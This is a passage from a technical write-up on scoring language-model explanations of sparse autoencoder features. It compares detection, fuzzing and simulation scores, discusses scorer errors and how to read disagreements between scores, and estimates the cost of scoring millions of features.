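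The two common kinds of negative are wrong marks in silent text, which doesn't activate the feature, and wrong marks in activating text. Their results differ most when an explanation describes only a topic or setting. Suppose the explanation is "sentences with a negated verb", the scorer accepts any mark in a sentence that fits, and the test has two positives and two negatives. If the negatives are in silent text, the scorer accepts both positives and rejects both negatives, for a score of 1. If they are in activating text, it accepts all four passages and scores 0.5. Fuzzing with negatives in silent text is therefore partly a detection test, since the scorer can often reject a passage without looking at the marks. Using activating text for the negatives prevents this, but the test then contains no silent passages and can't show whether the explanation also fits text that doesn't activate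 the feature.

According to the prompt, the passages contain the feature. This is true of negative examples that highlight the wrong tokens in activating text, but not of those taken from text where the feature is inactive, so the prompt suits the first kind better.

Highlighting lookalikes, words that often activate the feature but don't in the passage shown, would restore the penalty for broad explanations. A program could find them in the recorded activations. EleutherAI suggested two other ways to make harder negatives from activating text. One replaces the active token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature. The other uses a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out words, to change the relevant context, and could turn "please don't **stop**" into "please just **stop**". A researcher would have to run the subject model on each altered passage to check whether the feature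 still fires. Some features fire regardless of context, and for those the altered passage would be another positive.

### Can scorers reject a wrong mark?

These calculations all assume a perfect scorer. In 2024, with Llama 3 70B as the usual scorer, EleutherAI inspected individual features and found that fuzzing and detection largely agreed on correctly marked passages, but that fuzzing "utterly fails" on wrongly marked ones. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard and found this worrying, because random marks should be easy to reject. It proposed testing more sample answers and stronger models.

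The scorer may have judged the passage as a whole instead of the marked tokens. A wrongly marked activating passage still contains what the explanation describes, often a few words from the mark, so a scorer that judges the whole passage will output yes. This failure is easy to overlook because, as in detection, a scorer that output yes for everything would still get a plain accuracy of 0.71 on EleutherAI's mix of passages.

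More recent results are very different. Chen examined 1,000 stored Neuronpedia tests of 500 GPT-2 features, half scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash and half by Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini accepted about 6% of the wrongly marked passages and Llama about 9%, excluding a few negatives with a mark on the middle token. When Chen also ran two open models on the same features, Llama 3.1 70B rejected 97% of the wrongly marked passages and Gemma 3 27B rejected 87%.

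In the stored tests, both scorers rejected correct marks much more often than they accepted wrong ones, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Gemini's balanced accuracy of 0.864 implies that it accepted about 79% of the correctly marked passages, and Llama's 0.812 implies about 72%. Some of those rejections probably occurred because the explanations were too narrow, which is what the test should detect.

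Results from newer scorers don't show that the 2024 problem is solved, because the task changed too. Chen's negatives are passages where the feature never fires, and a scorer can reject many of them on topic alone. EleutherAI's negatives were activating passages with the wrong tokens marked. A fair comparison would give one scorer both kinds of negative for the same features, which Delphi's setting makes easy. Until someone reports that comparison, a high rejection rate on non-activating passages is weak evidence that the scorer uses the marks.

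Reporting the acceptance rate for correct marks separately from the rejection rate for wrong ones would make the score easier to interpret. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 could come from a scorer that accepts every correct mark and half of the wrong ones, which suggests a vague explanation or a scorer that ignores the marks. It could also come from a scorer that rejects every wrong mark and half of the correct ones, which suggests a narrow explanation.

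### Which active tokens to mark

A feature often fires on several tokens in a passage, some only weakly, so the program needs a rule for which ones to highlight. The simplest rule is to highlight every token with a nonzero activation. EleutherAI also allows a threshold, set as a share of the highest activation in the passage, when it shows examples to the explainer. It introduced the threshold because some features fire on so many tokens that highlighting them all would hide the important ones. It used 70% of the maximum in one set of experiments. Chen found that Neuronpedia's code uses 30% for the scorer's positive examples.

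The threshold can change what the scorer has to judge. The explainer prompt of Paulo and colleagues includes the phrase "over the moon", with activations of 5 on "over", 6 on "the" and 9 on "moon". A 30% threshold puts the cut-off at 2.7 and marks the whole phrase, while a 70% threshold puts it at 6.3 and marks only "moon". If the explanation is "common idioms", the first version is clearly correct, but a careful scorer might reject the second because "moon" alone is not an idiom.

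Leaving the threshold out causes the opposite problem. Suppose the "stop" feature fired at 2 on "don't" and 10 on "stop". Without a threshold, the program would mark both words, and a strict scorer given the explanation "the word *stop* after a negation" would answer no because "don't" is not "stop". With a 30% threshold, the program would mark only "stop", and the scorer would answer yes.

Setting the threshold relative to each passage's peak activation also removes information about strength. A token with an activation of 2 is highlighted in a passage that peaks at 2 but not in one that peaks at 10. The highlights look the same in passages with strong and weak activations, so an explanation gets no credit for predicting how strongly the feature fires.

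### Passages with several marks

Because every marked token has to fit, the number of marks affects the difficulty. As a rough model, suppose that the scorer judges each token separately, approving a correctly marked token with probability $a$ and a wrongly marked one with probability $b$. With $k$ marks per passage,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\big(a^k + 1 - b^k\big)$$

More marks make correct passages harder to accept and wrong ones easier to reject. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.80 for one mark, 0.86 for two, 0.82 for four and 0.69 for nine, even though the scorer judges single tokens equally well in each case. Real scorers don't judge tokens independently, and may well accept "over the moon" as one unit, so the effect should usually be smaller. But in the stored tests of Gemma 2 2B features that Chen examined, which used 127-token windows, positives had 9.2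 marks on average, so nine is not an extreme case. A difference in score between a feature that fires on single words and one that fires on long phrases may therefore partly reflect the number of marks.

A mark can also cover only part of a word, which can confuse the explainer before scoring begins. One recently scored explanation on Neuronpedia describes the marked tokens as "fragments of words that have been split across delimiters" and suggests text-encoding errors as a cause. That explanation is partly about the highlighting rather than the text. It would be nearly useless in detection, where the scorer sees no highlights, but a fuzzing scorer does see them and could match the description to the broken words.

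### The choice of scorer

Larger scorers give higher fuzzing scores to the same explanations. Paulo and colleagues report these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the scorer instead of the 70-billion-parameter one lowered the median score by 0.06 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. Claude did no better than the larger Llama on either. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlated across features, and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scorer's results into another's. A small scorer may therefore be good enough for finding the better-explained features in a dictionary, even though it gives lower scores.

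Fuzzing scores from separate runs are hard to compare, even when the same model does the scoring. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B locally on the 500 GPT-2 features, using the prompt and marks from Neuronpedia's code, its scores averaged 0.861, compared with 0.812 in the stored tests. The local run used different software and a fresh random sample of answers. The 0.05 gap is nearly as large as the one between the two Llama models in the table.

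Badly formatted replies cause further losses. In Chen's local runs, only 16 of 8,102 replies from Llama were unreadable, but a quarter of Gemma 3 27B's were, mostly because of malformed lists. Chen left out features without a usable score, which reduced the comparison for Gemma from 500 features to 386. If a program counted unreadable replies as "no" instead, the scorer would seem to reject correct marks and the explanation would look too narrow.

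Some of the loss may come from the cut-off between yes and no. On 50 GPT-2 features, Chen also tried Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, chosen in advance, its balanced accuracy on fuzzing was 0.797, but its AUROC was 0.949. Jev ranked correctly marked passages above wrongly marked ones almost every time, but many passages fell on the wrong side of the fixed cut-off. The gap was smaller on detection, at 0.803 against 0.893. Uneven mark counts may have helped with the fuzzing ranking, so the AUROC of 0.949 is weak evidence of how good the explanations are. The result still suggests that a scorer limited to 1s and 0s can give a low fuzzing score to an explanation that it applies well.

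## Reading disagreements between the three scores

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test different parts of an explanation, so an explanation can score well on one and badly on another. Across many features, the three scores tend to rise and fall together, but some pairs agree much more closely than others.

### How closely the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 explanations of features from their 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, spread over four layers. They used 100 activating contexts per feature, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer in all three protocols.

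They also computed two scores that apply only to whole contexts, so neither tests which token is active. Embedding scoring uses a small embedding model to rank contexts by their similarity to the explanation. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text. For a context $x$ and an explanation $z$, it computes $\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$, where $z_0$ is the dummy explanation "Various unrelated sentences". With a good explanation, this difference should be larger on activating contexts than on silent ones. Both scores are AUROCs for separating the two kinds of context. They need less compute than the other scores because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

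The Spearman correlations across the 800 explanations were:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlations differ from these by at most 0.02. Simulation and fuzzing scores depend on which tokens activate the feature, while detection, embedding and surprisal scores depend on which contexts activate it. Embedding scores are therefore a fair substitute for detection scores for roughly sorting features, but a poor substitute for simulation scores.

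Fuzzing agrees well with both detection and simulation, which agree much less with each other. The correlation between detection and simulation that remains after accounting for fuzzing is

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.73 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.73^2)(1-0.75^2)}} \approx -0.24$$

Among features with similar fuzzing scores, those with higher detection scores tend to have slightly lower simulation scores. This makes sense if fuzzing scores depend on recognising both the right passages and the right tokens, because two explanations could then get the same fuzzing score even if one is better for recognising passages and the other for recognising tokens.

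Sampling noise is too small to explain the 0.44. With 200 contexts, the standard error of a detection score is about 0.03, while the middle half of the detection scores for such a dictionary runs from 0.63 to 0.85. The simulator's own mistakes explain a little more. Paulo and colleagues repeated the simulation on 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Llama, and simulation then agreed better with every other score:

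| Correlation with simulation | Llama simulates | Claude simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

These 100 features had lower correlations than the full 800 to begin with, so only the change in correlation is informative. Even with the stronger simulator, detection and simulation scores agree only weakly. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the two protocols test.

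### Why an earlier study found no correlation

In 2024, EleutherAI found that the average of a GPT-2 feature's detection and fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with its simulation score. But for explanations written from random activating examples, detection and fuzzing scores were uncorrelated.

The fuzzing scorer's failure to reject wrong marks, described in the previous section, would explain this. Suppose that the scorer ignores the marks and accepts a fraction $a$ of all activating passages. EleutherAI put its wrong marks in activating passages too, so the scorer also accepts a fraction $a$ of those, and

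$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big(a + (1-a)\big) = \tfrac12$$

A better explanation raises $a$ and therefore the detection score, but the fuzzing score stays at 0.5 apart from noise. The real scorer probably didn't ignore the marks completely. It may have come closest to ignoring them with explanations written from random examples, which tend to be broader and so fit more of the passage around the mark.

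The later correlation of 0.73 shows that detection and fuzzing scores can agree, but it is less clear that the scorer could reject wrong marks. Paulo and colleagues describe fuzzing negatives as activating text with the wrong tokens marked, yet they list 100 non-activating examples for the correlation study. If the wrong marks were in non-activating text, fuzzing partly tested detection, which would explain some of the agreement.

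### Four features on which the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues also describe four features chosen because their scores diverge. One feature in layer 8 has a fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of only 0.43. Its explanation describes verbs that connect a subject to further information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The feature fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer accepted these words as correctly marked in fuzzing but rejected the same sentences in detection. It also wrongly accepted a sentence on which the feature does not fire, about a neuroscientist who "calls the research a technologic tour de force".

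Paulo and colleagues conclude that the explanation is specific about the tokens but too vague about the context. This fault lowers the detection score much more than the fuzzing score because linking verbs are common. If one token in 20 is a linking verb, independently of the others, a 32-token context contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. A scorer that accepted every context with a linking verb would get about 0.60 on detection. In fuzzing, a single random mark would land on a linking verb only one time in 20, so a scorer that accepted every marked linking verb would get about 0.98. If the word were as rare as "stop", both scores would be close to 1 despite the same fault.

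The real detection score is lower than 0.60 and worse than guessing. The remark about tone may explain this, since the neuroscientist sentence is formal and descriptive. In both activating sentences, "is" also follows "this", which the explanation doesn't mention. In another silent sentence that the scorer accepted, "is" follows "down the road". Two examples can't establish that the feature depends on "this", but silent contexts with "is" after other subjects would test it.

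Another feature in the same layer has a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. Its explanation describes web links with query parameters, the part of an address that requests particular data or actions. A fuzzing scorer only has to distinguish marks on links from marks on other text. The simulator has to predict which parts of the link are active, which the explanation doesn't specify. If a URL has ten tokens and the feature fires on one, a simulator that marks the whole URL has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives a correlation of about 0.3.

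The gap between the URL feature's fuzzing score of 0.97 and its simulation score of 0.19 also looks larger than it is, because simulation scores are usually low. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the median was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.29 for simulation. The URL feature scored well above the median for fuzzing and somewhat below it for simulation.

The remaining two features have conflicting simulation and embedding scores. One has a simulation score of 0.73 and an embedding score of 0.43. Its long explanation covers "logical operators and conjunctions", including "simple addition". In "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicted activity only on "plus". But "and" is also a conjunction, so a literal reading of the explanation would include it. The explanation seems to have scored well because the simulator inferred the narrower meaning,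 which a person reading the same words might not do.

The other feature has an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Its explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. Most of the activating sentences mention motion, which the embedding model detected. In one passage, however, the simulator marked "waited" and the "to" of "to speak", and missed the activation in "to close down". An explanation can thus describe the right kind of passage and still be nearly useless for predicting which tokens activate the feature.

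### The "stop" feature under all three protocols

The "stop" example shows the same patterns without any scorer errors. The last explanation in the table places the activity on "don't" or "won't" instead of "stop":

| Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing, wrong marks in activating text | Fuzzing, wrong marks in silent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad | 0.788 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 |
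| Narrow | 0.768 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong token | −0.11 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The broad explanation has a high fuzzing score and a lower detection score, like the linking-verb feature. The wrong-token explanation has the opposite pattern. The narrow explanation loses points on all three scores because it misses "won't stop". The disagreement that shows the first explanation is too broad appears only if the test includes the bus-stop context.

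### A diagnostic guide

"High" and "low" should be judged relative to other features in the same run, since a simulation score of 0.4 may be above average while a detection score of 0.4 is worse than guessing. A gap between scores also needs explaining only if it is larger than the noise. With 100 contexts of each kind, the difference between a detection and a fuzzing score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could be chance. With 20 activating and five silent contexts, as in many of Neuronpedia's stored tests, even a gap of 0.25 could be.

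When the three scores disagree, drawing new examples is a sensible first step. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When only the random draw of activating examples changed, this share was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on the two models tested, 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing, and about zero for simulation. When scores are this unstable, a feature's pattern of scores may well change on the next draw.

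If the pattern persists, these are the likeliest causes and the checks that would separate them:

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing high, detection low | The explanation gives the right kind of token but omits a condition on the context | Read the false alarms, then test silent contexts that contain the same token |
| Detection high, fuzzing low | The explanation gives the topic or the wrong token, or the scorer ignores the marks | Compare acceptance rates for correct and wrong marks |
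| Fuzzing high, simulation low | The explanation gives the right region but not the exact tokens, or the simulator is weak | Put wrong marks next to the active tokens, and try another simulator |
| Detection high, simulation low | The explanation describes a topic or setting | Split the correlation into credit within and between contexts |
| Simulation high, detection low | The explanation fits only the strongest activations, or the scorer's cut-off is too strict | Break down the hit rate by decile, and compute the AUROC |
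| All low | The explanation is wrong, the feature is noisy, or its effect on the output is easier to describe | Write another explanation from different examples, and examine the model's output |
| All high | The explanation is good, or it is too broad and the negatives are too easy | Test hard negatives and a shuffled explanation |

Kim and colleagues interpret a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a sign that the explainer found the general context but missed a pattern in the tokens. The scorer's acceptance rates show whether it is ignoring the marks instead. If the scorer rejects most of the correct marks, the explanation may point to another token, or the highlighting threshold may have left out part of a phrase.

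When the detection score is high and the simulation score is low, the split Chen uses shows directly whether the explanation finds the right passages but not the right tokens. If both parts of the split are near zero, the simulator may have failed, for example by returning badly formatted predictions.

The cause is hardest to identify when all three scores are low. The food feature from the section on choosing test text had a poor explanation only because the explainer read the wrong examples, so generating a second explanation is an easy check. Other features are hard to describe from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one with a detection score of 0.6 that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which is simple to describe from the output but complicated to describe from the preceding text.

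The two rates averaged in balanced accuracy can also help show whether an explanation is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that an explanation of a polysemantic unit is too narrow if it covers only one of the unit's several concepts. Such an explanation should have a low hit rate and few false alarms. An explanation of a context-specific unit is too broad if it omits the context, as when "bird" describes a unit that responds only to flying birds. This produces a high hit rate and many false alarms if the test includes birds that aren't flying.

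Kim and colleagues tested such readings by trying to sort features into five categories, including well explained, noisy, and missing a pattern in the tokens or the context. They compared the results with labels for 233 features of Gemma 2 9B, which one of the researchers had assigned with a language model's help. A rule that used detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, plus the similarity of feature directions, had an average F1 of 0.36 across the categories. It identified only 10% of the noisy features as noisy and classified 58% of them as well explained. A better rule may exist, because this one had a lenient cut-off for "well explained", an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that guessing gives.

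Three human experts working separately averaged only slightly higher, from 0.37 to 0.41, but found 67% to 87% of the noisy features. They relied mostly on the activating examples and the explanations and made little use of the scores. Score patterns are therefore more useful for choosing which examples to read than as a substitute for reading them.

### When all three scores are high

Agreement between the three scores is only weak evidence that an explanation isn't too broad, because all three usually draw their negatives at random. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested explanations under more natural conditions. They replaced part of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a sparse network in which 32 of 32,768 features are active at each token. Llama 3 8B then predicted every feature's activity from that feature's explanation.

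Explanations with higher detection or fuzzing scores led to fewer false alarms and fewer misses. But on average the predictions were right for only about 80% of the silent features. Although that rate would look respectable in a detection test, here it means about 6,500 false alarms per token, against 32 active features. Even a 99% rate would leave about 330 false alarms per token. Some of these errors must come from the small simulator, but Paulo and Belrose mainly blame explanations that are not specific enough.

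Writing new text from the explanation can expose the fault. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Natural text supported the description because the strongly activating passages contained the word "belt". But text that a language model wrote about belts did not activate the feature strongly. *FADE* also reports the opposite fault. Many Llama 3.1 8B neuron descriptions with high simulation scores covered only part of what strongly activated the neuron.

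Other faults show up only when you compare the feature with its neighbours. An expert in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a different feature. An explanation that mentioned only the prefix could score well on all three tests. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* gives the example of a feature labelled "plural nouns", a label that 100 other features in the collection share.

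Hard negatives are the natural next check, but they have to match the suspected fault. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) joins all of a feature's activating examples into one string, embeds it, and uses the most similar non-activating passages as negatives for detection. Like Delphi's embedding search, this probably favours passages on the same topic, which suits a feature for legal documents. For the "stop", "belt" or "sta" features, it would be more direct to list the words on which the feature fires and search the recorded text for non-activating passages that contain them.

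## What scoring costs at scale

Testing an explanation usually takes more tokens than writing it. In EleutherAI's 2024 counts, writing one explanation took 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing took 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens per prompt of five contexts. A test with 100 contexts needs 20 such prompts, which use about 16 times as many input tokens as writing the explanation.

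### Where the tokens go

Most of that input is instructions and solved examples, which are the same in every prompt. They take up about 600 of the roughly 850 input tokens that Paulo and colleagues use for each detection prompt. The five 32-token contexts being tested take up only 160, and the explanation and formatting take up the rest. The price therefore depends heavily on the number of contexts per prompt. Using ten would cut the total input by about a third, and using one would roughly quadruple it.

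Simulation needs longer prompts, each with only one context. All-at-once simulation reads its predictions from the probabilities at placeholder positions, and it uses about 1,050 input tokens per context and almost no output. Token-by-token simulation uses about 5,000 input tokens and 470 output tokens for each 32-token context. These counts fit the version in which the simulator writes out the passage with a number beside each token. If every token had a separate prompt, the 5,000 input tokens would allow only about 155 per prompt, too few for the solved examples.

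Paulo and colleagues estimate these totals for 100 contexts per feature:

| Protocol | Input tokens per feature | Of which repeated | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
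| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The dollar figures imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama, and $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude. They include repeated text at full price, although many services offer a discount through caching, which avoids processing the same opening text again. The figures also cover only 100 contexts. Paulo and colleagues used 200 in most of their tests, which would cost twice as much.

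With the same model, all-at-once simulation costs five to six times as much as fuzzing or detection. But it needs log-probabilities, which the leading closed models don't provide, so the $31,500 figure for Claude is hypothetical. A researcher without a local model would have to pay for the token-by-token method instead.

### Why the 2024 prices look lower

EleutherAI's post gives much lower prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $2,540 per million features for detection or fuzzing and $96,000 for simulation. With GPT-4o mini, the prices were $125 and $4,700. All of these prices cover only five contexts per feature. Scaled to 100 contexts per feature and 100,000 features, the Claude prices become $5,080 and $192,000, close to the later estimates for detection and token-by-token simulation.

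The post's headline estimate of $8,500 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features seems to cover writing each explanation and scoring it on five contexts. Detection with 100 contexts would cost about $82,000 for the same features.

On one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B took 4.3 seconds to score five contexts with detection or fuzzing and 73.9 seconds with simulation. Part of this 17-fold difference came from software that forced the simulator's output into a valid structured format. Simulation would probably have been slower even without that software, because it generated about 1,600 output tokens, compared with 12 for detection or fuzzing.

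*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) repeats the 17-fold difference without mentioning the forced format. It also says detection and fuzzing use about five times fewer tokens, but the token counts it lists differ by a factor of 32. The fivefold figure is closer to the later comparison with all-at-once simulation.

### A budget for 5.5 million features

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. A dictionary of 131,072 features for each layer gives 5,505,024 features in total. The table below prices 100 contexts per feature, first at the Llama prices above and then at those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models:

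| Protocol | Llama 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $32,400 | $20,300 | $10,200 |
| Fuzzing | $37,200 | $23,200 | $11,600 |
| Simulation, all at once | $198,000 | – | – |
| Simulation, token by token | $1,030,000 | $856,000 | $428,000 |

Writing the explanations would add only about $1,100, based on Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million features. That estimate looks low, because each feature's 40 example contexts alone contain 1,280 tokens, which would cost about $440 per million features at the same Llama price. Even so, writing the explanations would cost far less than scoring them.

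The Luna prices come from CostBench's *GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra & Luna) Usage Pricing*, which listed $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens on 10 October 2026. The batch service halves both prices but replies more slowly. The calculation assumes that Luna splits text into about as many tokens as the older models and answers without reasoning first. If Luna generated 500 reasoning tokens before each reply, billed at the output price, detection would cost about $86,000 instead of $20,300.

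Caching could reduce the cost. Luna's cached input tokens cost $0.02 per million, so if all the repeated text qualified, detection would cost about $8,500 at the standard rate, ignoring the small charge for storing it. But services often cache only text above a minimum length, commonly around 1,000 tokens, and the repeated part of a detection prompt has about 600.

Some providers let users combine batch and cache discounts. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1.00 per million input tokens, or $0.05 for cached tokens in a batch. Detection on all 5.5 million features would cost about $100,000 at the standard rate and as little as $21,000 with both discounts. Anthropic gives larger cache discounts on some newer models, charging 5% of the normal price for cached input to Claude Opus 5.5.

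A budget in tokens stays accurate longer than one in dollars because prices change. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Luna's prices fell by 80% on 30 July 2026. The $20,300 detection run would have cost about $101,500 the day before.

### What fewer contexts save and lose

The cost is proportional to the number of contexts, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Suppose that half of the contexts activate the feature, and that the scorer is right on 75% of each kind. The formula from the section on choosing test text then gives:

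| Contexts per feature | Detection cost for 5.5 million features, Llama price | Standard error of balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $64,700 | 0.031 |
| 100 | $32,400 | 0.043 |
| 50 | $16,200 | 0.061 |
| 20 | $6,500 | 0.097 |

Going from 100 contexts to 50 saves $16,200 and makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Two features' scores would then have to differ by about 0.17, instead of 0.12, for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

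An average over many features needs far fewer contexts for each. If the true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ between features, and $\sigma$ is the standard error of one feature's score, then the average over $N$ randomly chosen features has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{N}}$$

The spread of detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests suggests that $\tau$ is about 0.16, much larger than $\sigma$. With 1,000 features and 100 contexts each, the average score has a standard error of about 0.0052. Testing 2,000 features on 50 contexts each costs the same and reduces the standard error to 0.0038.

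Scoring 1,000 features from each of the 42 layers would be enough to estimate how well each layer's features are explained on average. Detection with 100 contexts per feature would then cost about $250 at the Llama price, instead of $32,400. Zhang and Wang also used a sample, testing about 28,000 features from more than 600 dictionaries. Scoring every feature makes sense when people will look up individual explanations and need to know how much to trust each one.

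### Whether a cheap scorer is enough

A more expensive scorer seems to add little to detection and fuzzing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about nine times as much as Llama 3.1 70B, but their scores for the same explanations had similar distributions. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.66 to 0.88 with Claude and from 0.67 to 0.86 with Llama. For detection, the ranges were 0.58 to 0.87 and 0.63 to 0.85. Similar distributions don't guarantee that two scorers agree on individual features, so running both on a few hundred features is a useful check before relying on the cheaper one.

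For simulation, the stronger model did raise the scores. The median was 0.33 with Claude, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.26 with Llama 8B. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection or fuzzing on Llama with the price of simulation on Claude. By that comparison, all-at-once simulation would cost 54 times as much as detection. Claude supports only the token-by-token method, which costs more than 370 times as much as detection.

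Running a small open model avoids per-token charges but still takes GPU time. Chen ran all-at-once simulation with Llama 3.1 8B on 11,590 sequences in 2 hours and 10 minutes, using one NVIDIA H200 GPU. At that speed, 100,000 features with 100 contexts each would take about 1,870 GPU-hours. This would cost less than the $3,600 estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model only if the GPU cost less than about $1.90 an hour.

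Much of the problem was the software, which used only 4.6% of the GPU's capacity on average because the CPU was busy sorting the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Chen notes that reading the eleven needed values directly would avoid the sorting, which could make the small model much cheaper to run. But on 49 GPT-2 features, the small model's average simulation score was only 0.194, compared with 0.331 for the commercial model Jev.

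Jev is also cheap, at $0.042 per million input tokens with no charge for output. Chen puts detection with 100 contexts at $58 per 100,000 features, about a tenth of the Llama estimate. Simulation saves less because each token needs its own question, and each question repeats the rating scale. It costs $931 with a two-level scale and $2,222 with a ten-level one. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the two-level scale lowered the average correlation by 0.019.

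### Screening first and spending more later

EleutherAI suggests using cheap methods to map out a dictionary and more expensive ones to examine selected features. Some features can be sorted without a language model. To find features that respond to a few particular tokens regardless of context, EleutherAI selected those with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then put each token into a sentence of 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still fired. Early layers of GPT-2 had many such features, and a list of tokens may be enough to explain them.

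Finding duplicate explanations takes little compute, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* gives a simple correction for them that needs no further scorer calls. Tests that use more compute can then check whether a shared explanation fits each feature.

Embedding scoring, which ranks contexts by their similarity to the explanation, is a natural next step. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features. A search for the best-explained of the 5.5 million features might then look like this, with 100 contexts per feature at every stage and the Llama prices:

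| Stage | Features tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | All | $2,800 |
| Detection | Best 30% by embedding score | $9,700 |
| Fuzzing | Best third of those by detection score | $3,700 |
| All-at-once simulation | Best tenth of those by fuzzing score | $2,000 |

The total is about $18,200, while running detection, fuzzing and all-at-once simulation on every feature would cost about $268,000.

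Keeping only the features with the best embedding scores reduces scoring costs, but it misses some that would score well on detection or fuzzing. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, embedding and detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.71. If the two scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, keeping the best 30% by embedding score would retain about 84% of the features in the top tenth for detection, and keeping the best 10% would retain about half. Embedding and fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.41, so under the same assumption, keeping the best 30% would retain about 59% of the top tenth for fuzzing.

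A very short detection test may be an equally good first screen. A test with ten contexts costs $59 per 100,000 features, and under the earlier assumptions about noise, its scores would have a correlation of about 0.75 with those from a full detection test. This is slightly better than embedding scoring, at almost the same price.

Either screen should mainly remove clearly bad explanations, because which features score highest can depend heavily on the contexts tested. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared the ten and twenty highest-scoring features from different random draws of activating examples. For simulation and detection, the lists overlapped about as much as randomly chosen lists would. Later stages should therefore use fresh contexts, so that features don't keep a lucky advantage. A random sample of rejected features should also go through all the stages to show what the screen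 wrongly rejects. Scoring 2,000 features with detection, fuzzing and all-at-once simulation would cost about $100 in total.

When choosing which features to test, their effect on the model can matter more than the quality of their explanations. Delisle and Tan tested 200 features from each SAE, 100 chosen at random and the 100 that did the most damage to the model when set to zero. This puts more of the budget into features that matter to the model's output, and comparing them with the random group shows whether they are unusual.

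The most expensive stage could be an agent that runs its own experiments on each feature. The cheapest investigation by Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39, enough to test about 66 features by detection at the Llama price. Yet *Automating interpretability with agents* reports scores of 82% for the agent's explanations, 84% for Delphi's and 58% for those by human experts. It presents this as weak evidence that feature quality limits the scores more than the explanation method does. If so, a larger budget would do little for features with no clear meaning, and an agent would be more useful for settling a specific doubt, such as whether a feature for "stop" requires a negation.

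## Checking that a score depends on the explanation

Part of a score may have nothing to do with the explanation. The test items may give away their answers, or the features may be so simple that nearly any pipeline would do well on them. Researchers check for this with controls, each of which keeps most of the pipeline and replaces one part:

| Control | What it replaces | What a high score on the control shows |
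|---|---|---|
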